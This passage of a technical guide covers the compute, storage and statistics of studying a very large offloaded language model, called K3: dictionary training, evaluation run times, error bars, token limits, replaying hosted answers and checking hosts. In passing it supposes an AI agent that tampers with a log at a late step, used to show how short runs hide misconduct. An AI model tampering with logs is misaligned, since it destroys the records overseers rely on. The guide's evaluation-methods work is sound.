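Training the dictionary itself takes less time. On a billion K3 vectors, a dictionary with 65,000 features would take about eight hours to train, and one with a million features would take about five days.

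#### Why a faster disk doesn't help

For a billion tokens, the GPU's arithmetic determines the run time. If the program runs a million tokens through each layer before loading the next, each read of K3 involves 17 minutes of computing and two minutes of loading from a fast disk, and the two can overlap. Buying enough CPU memory to hold K3 would therefore not shorten the 12-day run. With 1.6 million tokens per read, even the slow USB disk could load weights as fast as the GPU uses them, although the activations waiting for the next layer would occupy up to 206 GB of CPU memory.

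A GPU that held all of K3 in memory would have the same problem. Goodfire processed 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs that held K2, or 1,750 per GPU. K2 has 32 billion active parameters, so each GPU performed about 112 trillion useful operations per second. At that rate, one GPU would need about three weeks to run K3 on a billion tokens. Goodfire used 80 GPUs to process its 3 billion tokens in about six hours.

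A small group can reduce the time by stopping at an earlier layer, using a faster GPU or splitting the texts among several GPUs. It can also collect vectors from several layers in each pass. *DLM-Scope* typically trained 36 SAEs per model, with six sparsity settings at each of six layers. Collecting vectors from six K3 layers takes the same number of forward passes as collecting them from only the last of the six, but needs six times the storage.

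A researcher studying K3 also has to choose whether to collect the current block's running total or the weighted average that a layer receives. Saving all nine possible source vectors for a billion tokens would take 129 TB, so it is worth comparing the options with a few probes first.

#### What a smaller dictionary study can claim

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations with ones trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, even 5 million activations gave nearly as good a reconstruction. The individual features were much less stable:

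| Activations used | Features closely matching the full-data SAE, BatchTopK design | Same, ReLU design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Looser matches could be misleading. One feature from a 5-million SAE responded to medical words, especially those about cancer, while its nearest counterpart in the full-data SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code. But 100% agreement isn't realistic. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data learned substantially different features when only the random starting point changed.

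A small SAE can therefore support a claim about how well a few active features reconstruct K3's activations, but a claim that K3 has a particular feature needs more evidence. The researcher could train a second SAE on different texts, keep only the features that appear in both, and test those by editing activations.

These results don't show that 5 million tokens of text would be enough for K3. Ghosh's team kept a random 1% of the activations from a stream of 500 million tokens, so the model still had to process the whole stream, which would take K3 six days. K3 could process 5 million tokens in 1.4 hours and keep every activation, but neighbouring tokens have related activations, so the data would probably be less varied.

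#### Transcoders and ready-made dictionaries

Training a transcoder requires the MLP block's input and output vectors for every token, which take up 29 TB for one K3 layer and a billion tokens. The forward passes take the same 12 days. A cross-layer transcoder predicts the outputs of many layers together, and the vectors for all of K3's layers would take up about 2,700 TB for a billion tokens. The transcoder's parameter count also grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for their two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, so a small group could not train one for all of K3.

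A researcher who uses an existing dictionary avoids the long run and needs activations only from the texts under study. *Gemma Scope 2* provides SAEs for models of up to 27 billion parameters, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models of up to 35 billion. Many groups won't need offloading for models of this size. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* offers two SAEs for DeepSeek-R1. R1's 8-bit weights take about 52 seconds to read from a fast disk, so a study of 100,000 tokens would take one or two minutes. R1 is much more practical than K3 for a small group studying features in a very large model.

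## Evaluations that generate text, and the statistical power they lose

An evaluation measures how well or how often a model does something, such as solving mathematics problems or misleading a user. In many evaluations, the model writes its own answers. Offloading slows these evaluations the most because the model writes one token at a time.

Researchers usually respond by collecting fewer answers. This lowers the study's statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists.

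### How many reads each kind of evaluation needs

Generating n tokens means loading the offloaded weights n times, as Sheng and colleagues point out, so the only way to save time is to generate many answers at once. Suppose K3 has to generate 1,000-token answers to 200 questions, with weights loaded from CPU memory. Generating the answers one at a time takes about six days, even if the software loads only the experts that each token uses. Generating all 200 together takes at most 1,000 full weight reads, or 8.6 hours.

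Memory limits the batch size. K3's 69 delta-attention layers each store about 6 MB for every unfinished answer, so 200 answers need 83 GB, plus the KV cache of the other 24 layers. Sheng's team worked out a schedule that would fit up to twice as many long answers into the same memory by staggering their progress, but they didn't implement it.

The table gives the time K3 needs for 200 questions, assuming that all the answers run in parallel and have the same length.

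| Evaluation of 200 questions | Successive full reads | From CPU memory | From a fast disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers scored by probability | 1 | about 30 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Free answers of 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 8.6 hours | 34 hours |
| Reasoning of 20,000 tokens | 20,000 | 7 days | 28 days |
| Agent tasks with 30 replies of 1,000 tokens | 30,000 | 11 days | 42 days |

Scoring by probability avoids generation. In a multiple-choice test, the researcher gives the model the question and compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. For longer fixed answers, the model reads the question and the answer together, and the score is the sum of the log probabilities of the answer's tokens:

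score = Σ log p(token | question and earlier answer tokens)

Longer answers usually get lower totals, so the candidate answers should have similar lengths, or the researcher should divide each total by the number of tokens.

Probability scores are also less noisy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which 969 questions scored this way are enough to detect a 3-point difference between two models. Under its assumptions about question difficulty, generating one answer per question instead would take about 3,900. K3 could score 969 questions of 150 tokens each in under five minutes from a fast disk.

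However, a probability score measures what the model answers without reasoning first, which may differ from what it does in normal use. Yang and Armour compared 44 configurations of models that can run with or without thinking. Turning thinking on raised the average score across seven benchmarks by a median of 4.5 points, but the change varied by model family. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, while Alibaba's Qwen models lost 0.7. A probability score also can't show whether a model would plan a deception over several steps, or how it would use a tool.

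In agent tasks, the model must also wait for the result of each command and read it before writing the next one. If one task in a batch is waiting for a slow program, the software must either delay the whole batch or leave that task out of the next weight read.

Answers differ in length, and a batch finishes only when its longest answer does. If 199 answers end after 1,000 tokens and one continues to 8,000, a program that streams whole layers must read the model's weights 8,000 times instead of 1,000. Serving programs usually fill a finished answer's place in the batch with a waiting question, but near the end of an evaluation no questions are left.

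### Measured slowdowns

Yang and Armour ran the most useful test of offloaded evaluations so far. They used one GH200 and two Qwen3.5 models with 8-bit weights and thinking turned off:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights in CPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 68 of 118 GiB (57%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 344 of 378 GiB (91%) |

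Both models took MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Neither model fits in the GH200's GPU memory, so Yang and Armour couldn't time the same models there without offloading. They instead fitted a trend to seven smaller models that did fit, and compared each offloaded model with the trend at its number of active parameters. The offloaded runs:

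- took 7 to 19 times as long,
- had 0.04 to 0.22 times the throughput, and
- used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per generated token.

Energy use rose less than run time because the GPU was often waiting for weights. It drew 200 to 250 watts with offloading, compared with 290 to 700 watts when running models that fit in its memory. These figures exclude the CPU and its memory, which would raise the energy penalty by a further 10 to 40%.

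On MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench, the offloaded models scored within 1.2 points of the same models on a server with eight H100s, and on AIME within 6 points. The AIME difference is probably noise. The test has 30 problems, which each model attempted four times, so 6 points is about 7 answers out of 120. If the problems range evenly from easy to hard, two runs of the same model would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

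Offloading reduced throughput by a factor of about 5 to 25 in these results, which is roughly one order of magnitude rather than the several implied by the claim that it reduces throughput "by orders of magnitude". But the GH200 has an unusually fast link between its CPU and GPU, and each step processed 14 to 131 requests together. Over PCIe 5, weights would load four to seven times more slowly, which could bring the loss closer to two orders of magnitude.

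The loss can be even larger when the model writes one answer at a time. Yang and Armour also ran seven configurations this way on the eight H100s, without offloading, and got 71 to 190 tokens per second. That is 200 to 600 times the speed of K3 on a laptop, although K3 is much larger than any of those models. Even on the server, running without batching cut throughput by a factor of 11 on average.

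#### An early example

In 2023, Sheng and colleagues used FlexGen to run part of HELM, a collection of language-model benchmarks, on a GPU with 16 GB of memory. The model, OPT-IML-30B, had 30 billion parameters. It completed seven tasks with 9,488 prompts in 21 hours, including the time to download the data and calculate the scores. Four of the tasks show how much the length of the text mattered:

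| Task | Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Prompts | Minutes | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on US foreign policy | 512 | 1 | 1,008 | 33 | 2.0 |
| Reasoning in plain language | 512 | 20 | 1,584 | 100 | 3.8 |
| Matching patterns | 256 | 50 | 1,584 | 118 | 4.5 |
| Summarising news articles | 1,984 | 64 | 1,568 | 902 | 34.5 |

The summaries took 72% of the total time, partly because their prompts were the longest. The run showed that a large evaluation was possible on a cheap GPU, but no answer was longer than 64 tokens. A current model may generate tens of thousands of reasoning tokens before it answers.

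### How precise a small evaluation is

The formula for the margin of error of a probe's accuracy also applies to a model's score on n independent questions. The margin is 1.96 times the standard error, √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the score. The standard error is the typical distance between the score and the model's true accuracy.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a study would usually detect. For two models that each answer n separate questions, it is about:

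minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equally good, and the 0.84 sets the power to 80%. Giving both models the same questions instead of separate ones lowers the minimum detectable effect slightly, from about 14 points to 13.2 in Miller's example with 198 questions and one answer to each.

Safety evaluations often look for rare behaviour and find none. If the behaviour has a true rate r, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

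r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n

The table applies these formulas to different numbers of answers.

| Answers per model | 95% margin of error near 50% | Minimum detectable effect near 50% | Highest plausible rate after zero cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points | 28 points | 5.8% |
| 200 | ±6.9 | 14 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | 6.3 | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 | 2.8 | 0.06% |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many. Doubling the number of answers halves the upper bound on how often a rare behaviour occurs, but that bound is high for small samples. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers has only an 18% chance of appearing in a sample of 200.

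### A week on a laptop

With WASTE on a laptop, K3 generated about 0.33 tokens per second. In Bambini's demonstration, it took 49 seconds to reply that the capital of Italy is Rome. At 0.33 tokens per second, the laptop could generate about 200,000 tokens in a week, enough for 200 answers of 1,000 tokens or 10 answers of 20,000.

With 200 answers from each of two models, a study would detect a true difference of 14 points 80% of the time. It would miss a 10-point difference about half the time and a 5-point difference 83% of the time. Collecting both sets of answers at this speed would take two weeks. If the study had only one week for both models, it would collect 100 answers from each, and the smallest difference it could detect 80% of the time would rise to 20 points.

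Many effects that matter are smaller than this. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of biases that language models don't mention, reported 52 biases with an average size of 3.4 points. It used 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs per concept, and the 95% confidence intervals were 5.7 points wide on average. With 200 pairs, the intervals would have been roughly 2 to 3.5 times as wide, so most of these biases would have been indistinguishable from zero.

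The figure of 200 answers is also slightly too high because it leaves out the time to read the questions. WASTE reads prompts at 0.47 tokens per second, according to the code review on the discussion page for Moonshot AI's K3. With 200-token questions, the weekly total falls to about 175 answers. The delay is much longer for agent tasks. If a task requires K3 to read 20,000 tokens of code, the reading alone takes almost 12 hours.

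Even scoring by probability is slow on this laptop because WASTE doesn't batch questions. A 150-token question takes more than five minutes, so the laptop can score about 1,900 questions per week. All these results apply to WASTE's compressed version of K3.

Other laptop programs would generate a similar number of answers in a week. WARP, the faster successor to WASTE, could generate 270 to 375 answers of 1,000 tokens, which would lower the minimum detectable effect only to between 10 and 12 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could generate 127 to 435 answers at the speeds Li measured on a MacBook Air.

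A desktop computer with a GPU, a fast disk and 128 GB of memory should do better by generating 200 answers at a time. At 34 hours per batch, it could produce nearly 1,000 answers in a week using K3's original weights. The researcher would have to write the batching code.

### Intervals for ten answers

Ten long reasoning answers are too few for the usual error bars, which extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy. This method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), a result about averages of large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often.

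The method also gives a perfect score a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Correct out of 10 | Usual 95% interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 42–98% | 40–89% |
| 9 | 71–109% | 60–98% |
| 10 | 100–100% | 72–100% |

A simple Bayesian interval works about as well. It starts from the assumption that every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely. For ten correct answers out of ten, it runs from 72 to 99.8%. Bayesian methods are also easier to extend to comparisons between models and to groups of related questions.

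A better interval doesn't add information. If one model gets all ten questions right and another gets six right, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.09, so even this 40-percentage-point difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. Bowyer and colleagues found this test too cautious with small samples, but no method can reliably rank two models of similar ability from ten answers each.

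### Related questions and repeated answers

As with probes, these formulas assume that the questions are independent. Researchers with slow hardware have a reason to use related questions, because the model can read a passage once and then answer several questions about it. On the laptop, reading a 1,000-token passage takes 35 minutes.

Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of questions from the same group:

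clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers all ordered pairs of different questions within a group. The added term is large when the model tends to get all the questions in a group right or all of them wrong. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage, it was 10% larger than the ordinary one.

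*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect by drawing the same number of questions from fewer sources. For school mathematics problems generated from templates, the score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real programming tasks. Forty tasks from two code repositories gave a score about as precise as one from 26 tasks chosen at random.

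With very few groups, the clustered standard error also becomes unreliable. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole repositories. Its 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time when the tasks came from two repositories, and never when they came from one, because differences between repositories can't be estimated from just one. When Qiu instead estimated this variation from earlier results and widened the ordinary intervals to match, they contained the true score 93 to 98% of the time. Other groups have often published such results for public benchmarks, so an offloaded study may not need to generate any extra text.

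Repeated answers to one question form a group too. Miller divides the variance of an average score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of each answer. With n questions and K answers to each:

variance = (variance between questions + average variance within a question ÷ K) ÷ n

Repeating questions reduces only the second part. If difficulty is spread evenly, the two parts are 1/12 and 1/6, and 200 answers give the following standard errors:

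| Questions | Answers to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 points |
| 50 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 7.1 |

For a fixed number of answers, new questions are therefore better than repeats. Repeats make sense when the test has a limited number of questions, as AIME does. In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising K from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points, but the laptop would take ten weeks per model instead of one.

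Sampling several answers per prompt can also weaken the bound on how often a rare behaviour occurs. Finding no cases in 200 answers to 20 prompts doesn't necessarily rule out a rate above 1.5%. If all ten answers to a prompt always turn out the same way, the effective sample size is 20, and the behaviour could still occur on about 14% of prompts.

Always choosing the most probable token makes it unnecessary to repeat questions, but it doesn't make the score from a single set of answers more precise. In Miller's example where question difficulty is evenly spread, variance between questions replaces the variance within each question's answers, and the total variance for one answer per question stays the same. Choosing the most probable token can also change the expected score, which rises from 67% to 75% in another of his examples.

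#### Graded answers

Free-form answers often need a grader, and many studies use another language model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that disagreement between such judges adds an error that more questions can't reduce. If equally reasonable judges differ in their average scores by a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error with 200 answers and one judge rises from 3.5 to 4.6 points. With unlimited answers, it would still be 3 points. Using several judges reduces this error and takes little extra time here, because grading doesn't require the offloaded model.

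### Shorter answers and easier questions

Limiting the length of a slow model's answers to save time can distort an evaluation more than using a small sample, because the limit shifts the score in one direction and the error bars don't include that shift.

Yang and Armour limited answers to between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark. They counted an answer as wrong if it reached the limit before giving a result. On average, 3% of answers reached the limit with thinking off and 17% with thinking on. For the four Qwen configurations that lost the most from thinking, the share was 25 to 62%. Thinking may therefore have appeared to harm these models mainly because their answers reached the token limit.

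They then reran four thinking configurations with limits of up to 128,000 tokens. Scores were 7 to 25 points higher on AIME 2026 and 6 to 21 points higher on LiveCodeBench than with a limit of 32,000. The ranking also changed, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash moving from last of the four on AIME at 32,000 tokens to first at the highest limit.

An offloaded study would probably need a much lower limit than 32,000 tokens. On the laptop, cutting answers from 20,000 tokens to 4,000 raises the weekly total from 10 answers to 50. Suppose the true accuracy is 60% and the limit lowers the measured accuracy to 45%. The 50 short answers give a standard error of 7 points, but the typical error, including the 15 lost points, is √(7² + 15²), or about 17 points. Ten complete answers give a typical error of about 15 points. The estimate from the short answers is therefore no more accurate, and its error bars are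 less than half as wide as they should be.

Comparisons between models don't cancel this bias, because some models write longer answers than others. A steering vector or another edit to one model can also make its answers longer, so that more of them reach the limit and the edit seems to reduce the model's ability. In a test for misconduct, a low limit can hide the behaviour altogether. For example, an agent that would tamper with a log at its twentieth step can't do so in a run that stops after ten steps.

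Leaving out the unfinished answers creates the opposite bias. The score on finished answers is:

score on finished answers = overall score ÷ (1 − share unfinished)

If the overall score is 60% and a quarter of the answers are unfinished, this gives 80%. Yang and Armour treat the result as an optimistic upper bound, since it assumes the unfinished answers would have been right as often as the others. Harder questions usually need longer answers, so the true figure is probably lower. A fair report gives the limit, the share of answers that reached it, and both scores.

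Dropping hard questions in advance has a similar effect and can also hide differences between models. Suppose two models take a test with 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. Both score 95% on the easy questions, but they score 60% and 30% on the hard ones. Their overall scores differ by 15 points, a difference that disappears if the hard questions are dropped.

Hard questions can also drop out when time runs out. If the model generates 200 answers in parallel and the researcher stops it after a week, the finished ones will mostly be short answers to easier questions. Running the questions in random order in smaller batches is safer, as long as the researcher finishes every batch they start, because stopping early then leaves a smaller random sample of the same test.

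## Getting stronger evidence from few runs

An offloaded model processes existing text much faster than it generates new text, so when a sample is too small, the first thing to try is generating the text on another computer. The remedies below are listed in recommended order.

### Generating elsewhere and reading locally

Moonshot AI hosts K3, and other companies can too, because the weights are open. A researcher can buy answers from a host, then run each question and answer through the offloaded copy as fixed text to get the activations. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so the 200,000 tokens a laptop could generate in a week would cost $3, plus 12 cents for 200 questions of 200 tokens each.

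Replaying those 240,000 tokens requires reading all the weights once. On the desktop setup from the earlier estimates, computing takes about 250 seconds and loading from a fast disk takes 122 seconds, so a layer-by-layer run finishes in four to six minutes. Generating the answers on the same computer would take 34 hours. For 200 reasoning answers of 20,000 tokens each, the host charges $60 and the replay takes a little over an hour, compared with 28 days to generate them on the desktop. Replaying saves little time on the laptop, because WASTE processes prompts almost as slowly as it generates text.

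Larger samples also become affordable. The host would generate 5,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each for $75. If the other model also generates 5,000 answers, the minimum detectable effect falls from 14 points to 2.8.

The transcript has to contain every token the model read and wrote, including the reasoning and the chat format's markers. K3 always reasons before it answers, and Moonshot's API evidently returns that reasoning, since Moonshot requires clients to send it back in longer conversations. A host that returns only a summary of the reasoning can't provide the full transcript.

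#### Checking that the host served the same model

Companies that host a model sometimes serve a compressed or faulty version of it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites Moonshot's test of companies hosting its Kimi K2 model, in which some hosts' versions matched the reference model's tool use only 61 to 72% of the time.

The replay supplies a check at no extra cost, because the offloaded copy computes a probability for every token the host wrote. If the host sampled from the same probabilities, the average surprise of its tokens should equal the average entropy, which is the surprise the model itself expects at each position:

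gap = average of [−log p(token) − entropy]

The expected gap is zero. If the surprise of a token has a standard deviation of about 1, then 200,000 tokens are enough to measure the gap to within about 0.002. The researcher has to apply the host's sampling settings first, such as the temperature (which controls how randomly tokens are chosen) and any rule that excludes unlikely tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues tested a related check that uses only the surprise, and a more sensitive one that also needs the host's random seed. With the seed, they could tell a 4-bit version of a 16-bit model from the original within 300 tokens. Detecting 8-bit compression of the KV cache alone typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Without the seed, they needed roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens, still well within 200,000.

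A dishonest host can easily fool a check based only on average surprise by adjusting a compressed model's temperature until the average looks right. In tests, this brought detection close to chance. Asking for answers at temperature zero allows a stricter check, since every token should then be the offloaded copy's most probable one, apart from near-ties. But a host could serve the proper model for these requests and the compressed one for all others.

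The researcher's own setup may also cause a small mismatch. Karvonen's team found that switching from vLLM to Hugging Face's code changed the results for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model about as much as compressing the KV cache did. An offloaded K3 will probably run different code from the host's, so the researcher should first measure the gap on transcripts from Moonshot's own API. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a quick way to check another host before buying many answers from it. The test compares the host's one-token replies with those from a trusted service and uses at most a few hundred output tokens.

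Replay covers only answers the unedited model has already given. It can show how a steering vector changes the probability of those answers, but the researcher has to generate locally to see what the steered model would write.

### Asking both models the same questions

If two models or two versions of one model answer the same questions, the researcher can subtract the scores question by question. The variance of one such difference is:

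Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

When both have accuracy p and their scores have a correlation of ρ, this becomes 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). The minimum detectable effect with n questions is then:

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) ÷ n)

For 200 questions and an accuracy near 50%:

| Correlation between the scores | Questions on which the two disagree | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 14 points |
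| 0.5 | 25% | 9.9 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 6.3 |

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, and their per-question results have a correlation of 0.3. Detecting that difference in accuracy with 80% power takes 1,028 questions if both models answer the same ones, or about 1,470 per model if they answer separate sets. In 40 real comparisons between models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using shared questions reduced the number needed by a median factor of 2.15.

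Pairing helped much less in Miller's example, where it lowered the minimum detectable effect only from about 14 points to 13.2. Random token sampling probably explains most of the difference, because it adds noise that two models don't share. Three of Kotawala's four tests were multiple-choice, and scoring those usually involves no sampling.

Averaging several answers to each question removes much of that noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how far apart two models must score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be significant:

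| Comparison | One answer per problem | Average of many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate problems | 11 points | 8 points |
| Same problems | 8 | 2–4 |

Generating many answers per problem is practical with a hosted model but rarely with an offloaded one. Studies that use offloading gain most from pairing when they compare edited and unedited runs on fixed text. Both runs can share a single read of the weights. Their results are also highly correlated, because nothing is sampled and a mild edit doesn't change most answers.

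Pairing can also make a result look more certain than it is. One of Kotawala's pairs differed by 6.6 points on MMLU-Pro and seemed to need only 432 questions. But the gap came mainly from certain subjects, and correcting for this raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the test contains. Sample-size calculators can also mislead. Three of the five methods Kotawala tried give the number for one group, and a user who multiplies it by (1 − ρ) gets 515 questions in the example above, half the right number.

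### Choosing fewer questions

Some questions reveal more about a model than others. Item response theory, which comes from human testing, describes the chance of a right answer by the model's ability θ, the question's difficulty b, and how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, a:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

information = a²P(1 − P)

A question the model has a 50% chance of getting right is about five times as informative as one it has a 95% chance of getting right.

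Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, reported that 100 selected questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a knowledge test with about 14,000. Later comparisons with random selection have been less favourable. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, compared several methods on 70 benchmarks. These are the average errors in percentage points:

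| Questions kept | tinyBenchmarks | Random | BestRand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of each text benchmark | 7.5 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| 10% of each text benchmark | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 50% of each text benchmark | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 10% of each agent benchmark | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.8 |

BestRand, their own method, draws many random subsets from a pool of questions. It then runs a few models that need little compute on the questions and keeps the subset on which their scores come closest to their scores on the whole pool. On average, BestRand improves modestly on plain random selection, but it makes a badly unrepresentative subset less likely.

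Careful selection may help more when a test is very small. With ten MMLU questions, tinyBenchmarks could consistently rank models only if they were at least 12.5 points apart, while random selection needed a gap of 20 points, according to *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025). Neither ten-question test is good enough for most research. With 500 questions, both methods needed a gap of 2 points.

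Noise in the answers limits all these methods. Wang points out that if a model sometimes gets a question right and sometimes wrong, a few earlier answers are weak evidence of how difficult the question is.

Ling and colleagues found that models tend to fail on the same questions, so an unlucky subset is usually too easy or too hard for all models. Part of the error therefore cancels when two models are tested on the same subset. Less of it cancels for unusual models, such as a K3 with a steering vector or missing experts, which may fail on questions that are easy for ordinary models. Unusual models also make it riskier to skip whole benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts missing benchmark scores from known ones, with a median error below 15% on 35 of 49 benchmarks, but editing a model could easily break the usual relation between scores.

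#### Why adaptive tests suit offloading badly

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the earlier answers. In *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), for example, every model first answers the same ten questions, and the program then repeatedly picks the question that is most informative at the model's estimated ability. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites work in which such methods cut the number of questions by up to 90%, usually by drawing on questions whose difficulty researchers had already measured.

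With offloading, an adaptive test can take longer than a fixed test with more questions, because adaptive questions have to run one at a time. If K3 generates 1,000-token answers from CPU memory, 50 adaptive questions in sequence take about 37 hours, while 200 fixed questions in parallel take 8.6 hours. Unless the software can't batch questions, it is better to choose the whole set in advance. The set can be random, or chosen with BestRand if it is possible to run small models on the test first.

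### Deciding in advance when to stop

When runs are slow, people are tempted to check the results every day and stop when a difference becomes significant. If two models are equally good, testing for a difference at five evenly spaced points, each at the usual 5% level, raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14%.

The simplest remedy is to set the number of questions in advance and test once at the end. A researcher who also wants to check the results halfway through can keep the total false-alarm rate at 5% by requiring a difference of 2.18 standard errors at both checks instead of 1.96. Methods that allow a check after every answer are stricter. For a test the size of MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that one such method needed 2.15 times as many questions as a single test at the end.

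Checking the results early saves time only if the study needs several batches. On an offloaded K3, a batch of 100 answers takes almost as long as a batch of 200 because both need the same number of weight reads. Splitting 200 answers into two batches therefore nearly doubles the run time unless the study stops after the first. On a laptop that generates one answer at a time, stopping halfway saves half the time.

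Stopping at the first case of a rare behaviour causes a different error. Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the researcher reports one case divided by the number of answers so far. Sometimes the first case comes early by luck, which makes the reported rate far too high. Over many such studies, the reported rate would average 4.7%. Choosing the number of answers in advance avoids this bias.

### Combining a few costly measurements with many cheap ones

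Suppose a researcher wants to know how accurate K3 is with a steering vector. No host will run the vector, and generating thousands of answers locally would take too long. But the offloaded model can quickly score thousands of multiple-choice questions by the probability it gives each option, without reasoning. Its accuracy may be different when it reasons, and the researcher can estimate the difference by generating reasoned answers to a small sample of the questions.

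Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. Its basic form is:

estimate = average cheap score on N questions + average (costly score − cheap score) on n other questions

variance = Var(cheap) ÷ N + Var(costly − cheap) ÷ n

A study might have 200 generated answers and 5,000 quick scores, with accuracies near 50%. At 150 tokens per question, the quick scores take about 13 minutes of computing. If the two kinds of score agree on 90% of questions, the standard error is 2.3 points, compared with 3.5 from the generated answers alone. That is as precise as about 455 generated answers. If they agree on only 75%, the standard error is 3.6 points, so the quick scores don't help. Later versions of the method give the quick scores less weight when they agree poorly with the generated answers.

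The correction is valid only if the questions with generated answers are a random sample. If the researcher picks questions with short answers to save time, the correction will be based on easy questions and the estimate for the rest will be biased. The method can also be used for grading, with a language model grading every answer and people grading a random few.

#### Rare behaviours

When a behaviour occurs only once in thousands of answers, researchers can sometimes measure its probability in an offloaded model without generating answers until it appears. If writing a particular sentence would count as the behaviour, one forward pass over that sentence gives its probability, even if it is one in a billion. This is only a lower bound on the rate of the behaviour, because the model could express the same thing in other words.

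Another approach is to look harder where cases are likely. Suppose a small model or a probe screens 10,000 prompts and flags 500 as risky. The researcher runs K3 on 100 random flagged prompts and 100 random unflagged ones, and finds 20 cases among the flagged prompts and none among the others. The estimated overall rate is:

5% × 20% + 95% × 0% = 1%

Without the screen, a sample of 200 prompts would probably have contained about two cases, too few to study. The screen is a good way to find examples, but it may miss some. Even with no cases found in 100 unflagged prompts, the rate among unflagged prompts could be as high as 3%, which would add 2.8 percentage points to the overall rate.

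### Rehearsing on a smaller model

Debugging on K3 wastes hours, so the code and the analysis plan should first work on a model that fits on the GPU. Results from a small model can also reduce the number of hypotheses to test on K3. Testing 20 at once requires a stricter significance threshold for each, to keep the chance of any false positive at 5%. If results from a small model leave only three, each test needs about 30% fewer questions for the same power.

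This works only if findings carry over from small models to larger ones, and the evidence that they do is thin. Desai and colleagues report that the same steering method changed answers steadily in five models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. This is encouraging, but the paper looks unfinished, since one caption still contains an instruction to replace dummy values. Méloux and colleagues, however, found circuits less stable in Llama-3.2-1B than in the much smaller GPT-2, and the host checks in *DiFR* worked less well on a mixture-of-experts model than on two conventional ones. Nobody appears to have measured how often a finding from a small model holds in one with a trillion parameters.

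A survey of 184 interpretability studies, described in *NDIF*, found a 40% gap on MMLU between the models that researchers commonly analyse and the most capable ones. A small model can't show how K3 does a task that the small model can't do. It is therefore worth using part of the K3 run to test a few hypotheses that failed the screening. These tests add little time when they share a weight read, and they show how much the screening would have missed.

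The best rehearsal model resembles the large one. For K3, a mixture-of-experts model with Kimi Delta Attention is better than a Llama model of the same size. The code for attention residuals still needs a separate test on a few of K3's layers.

### Leaving offloading

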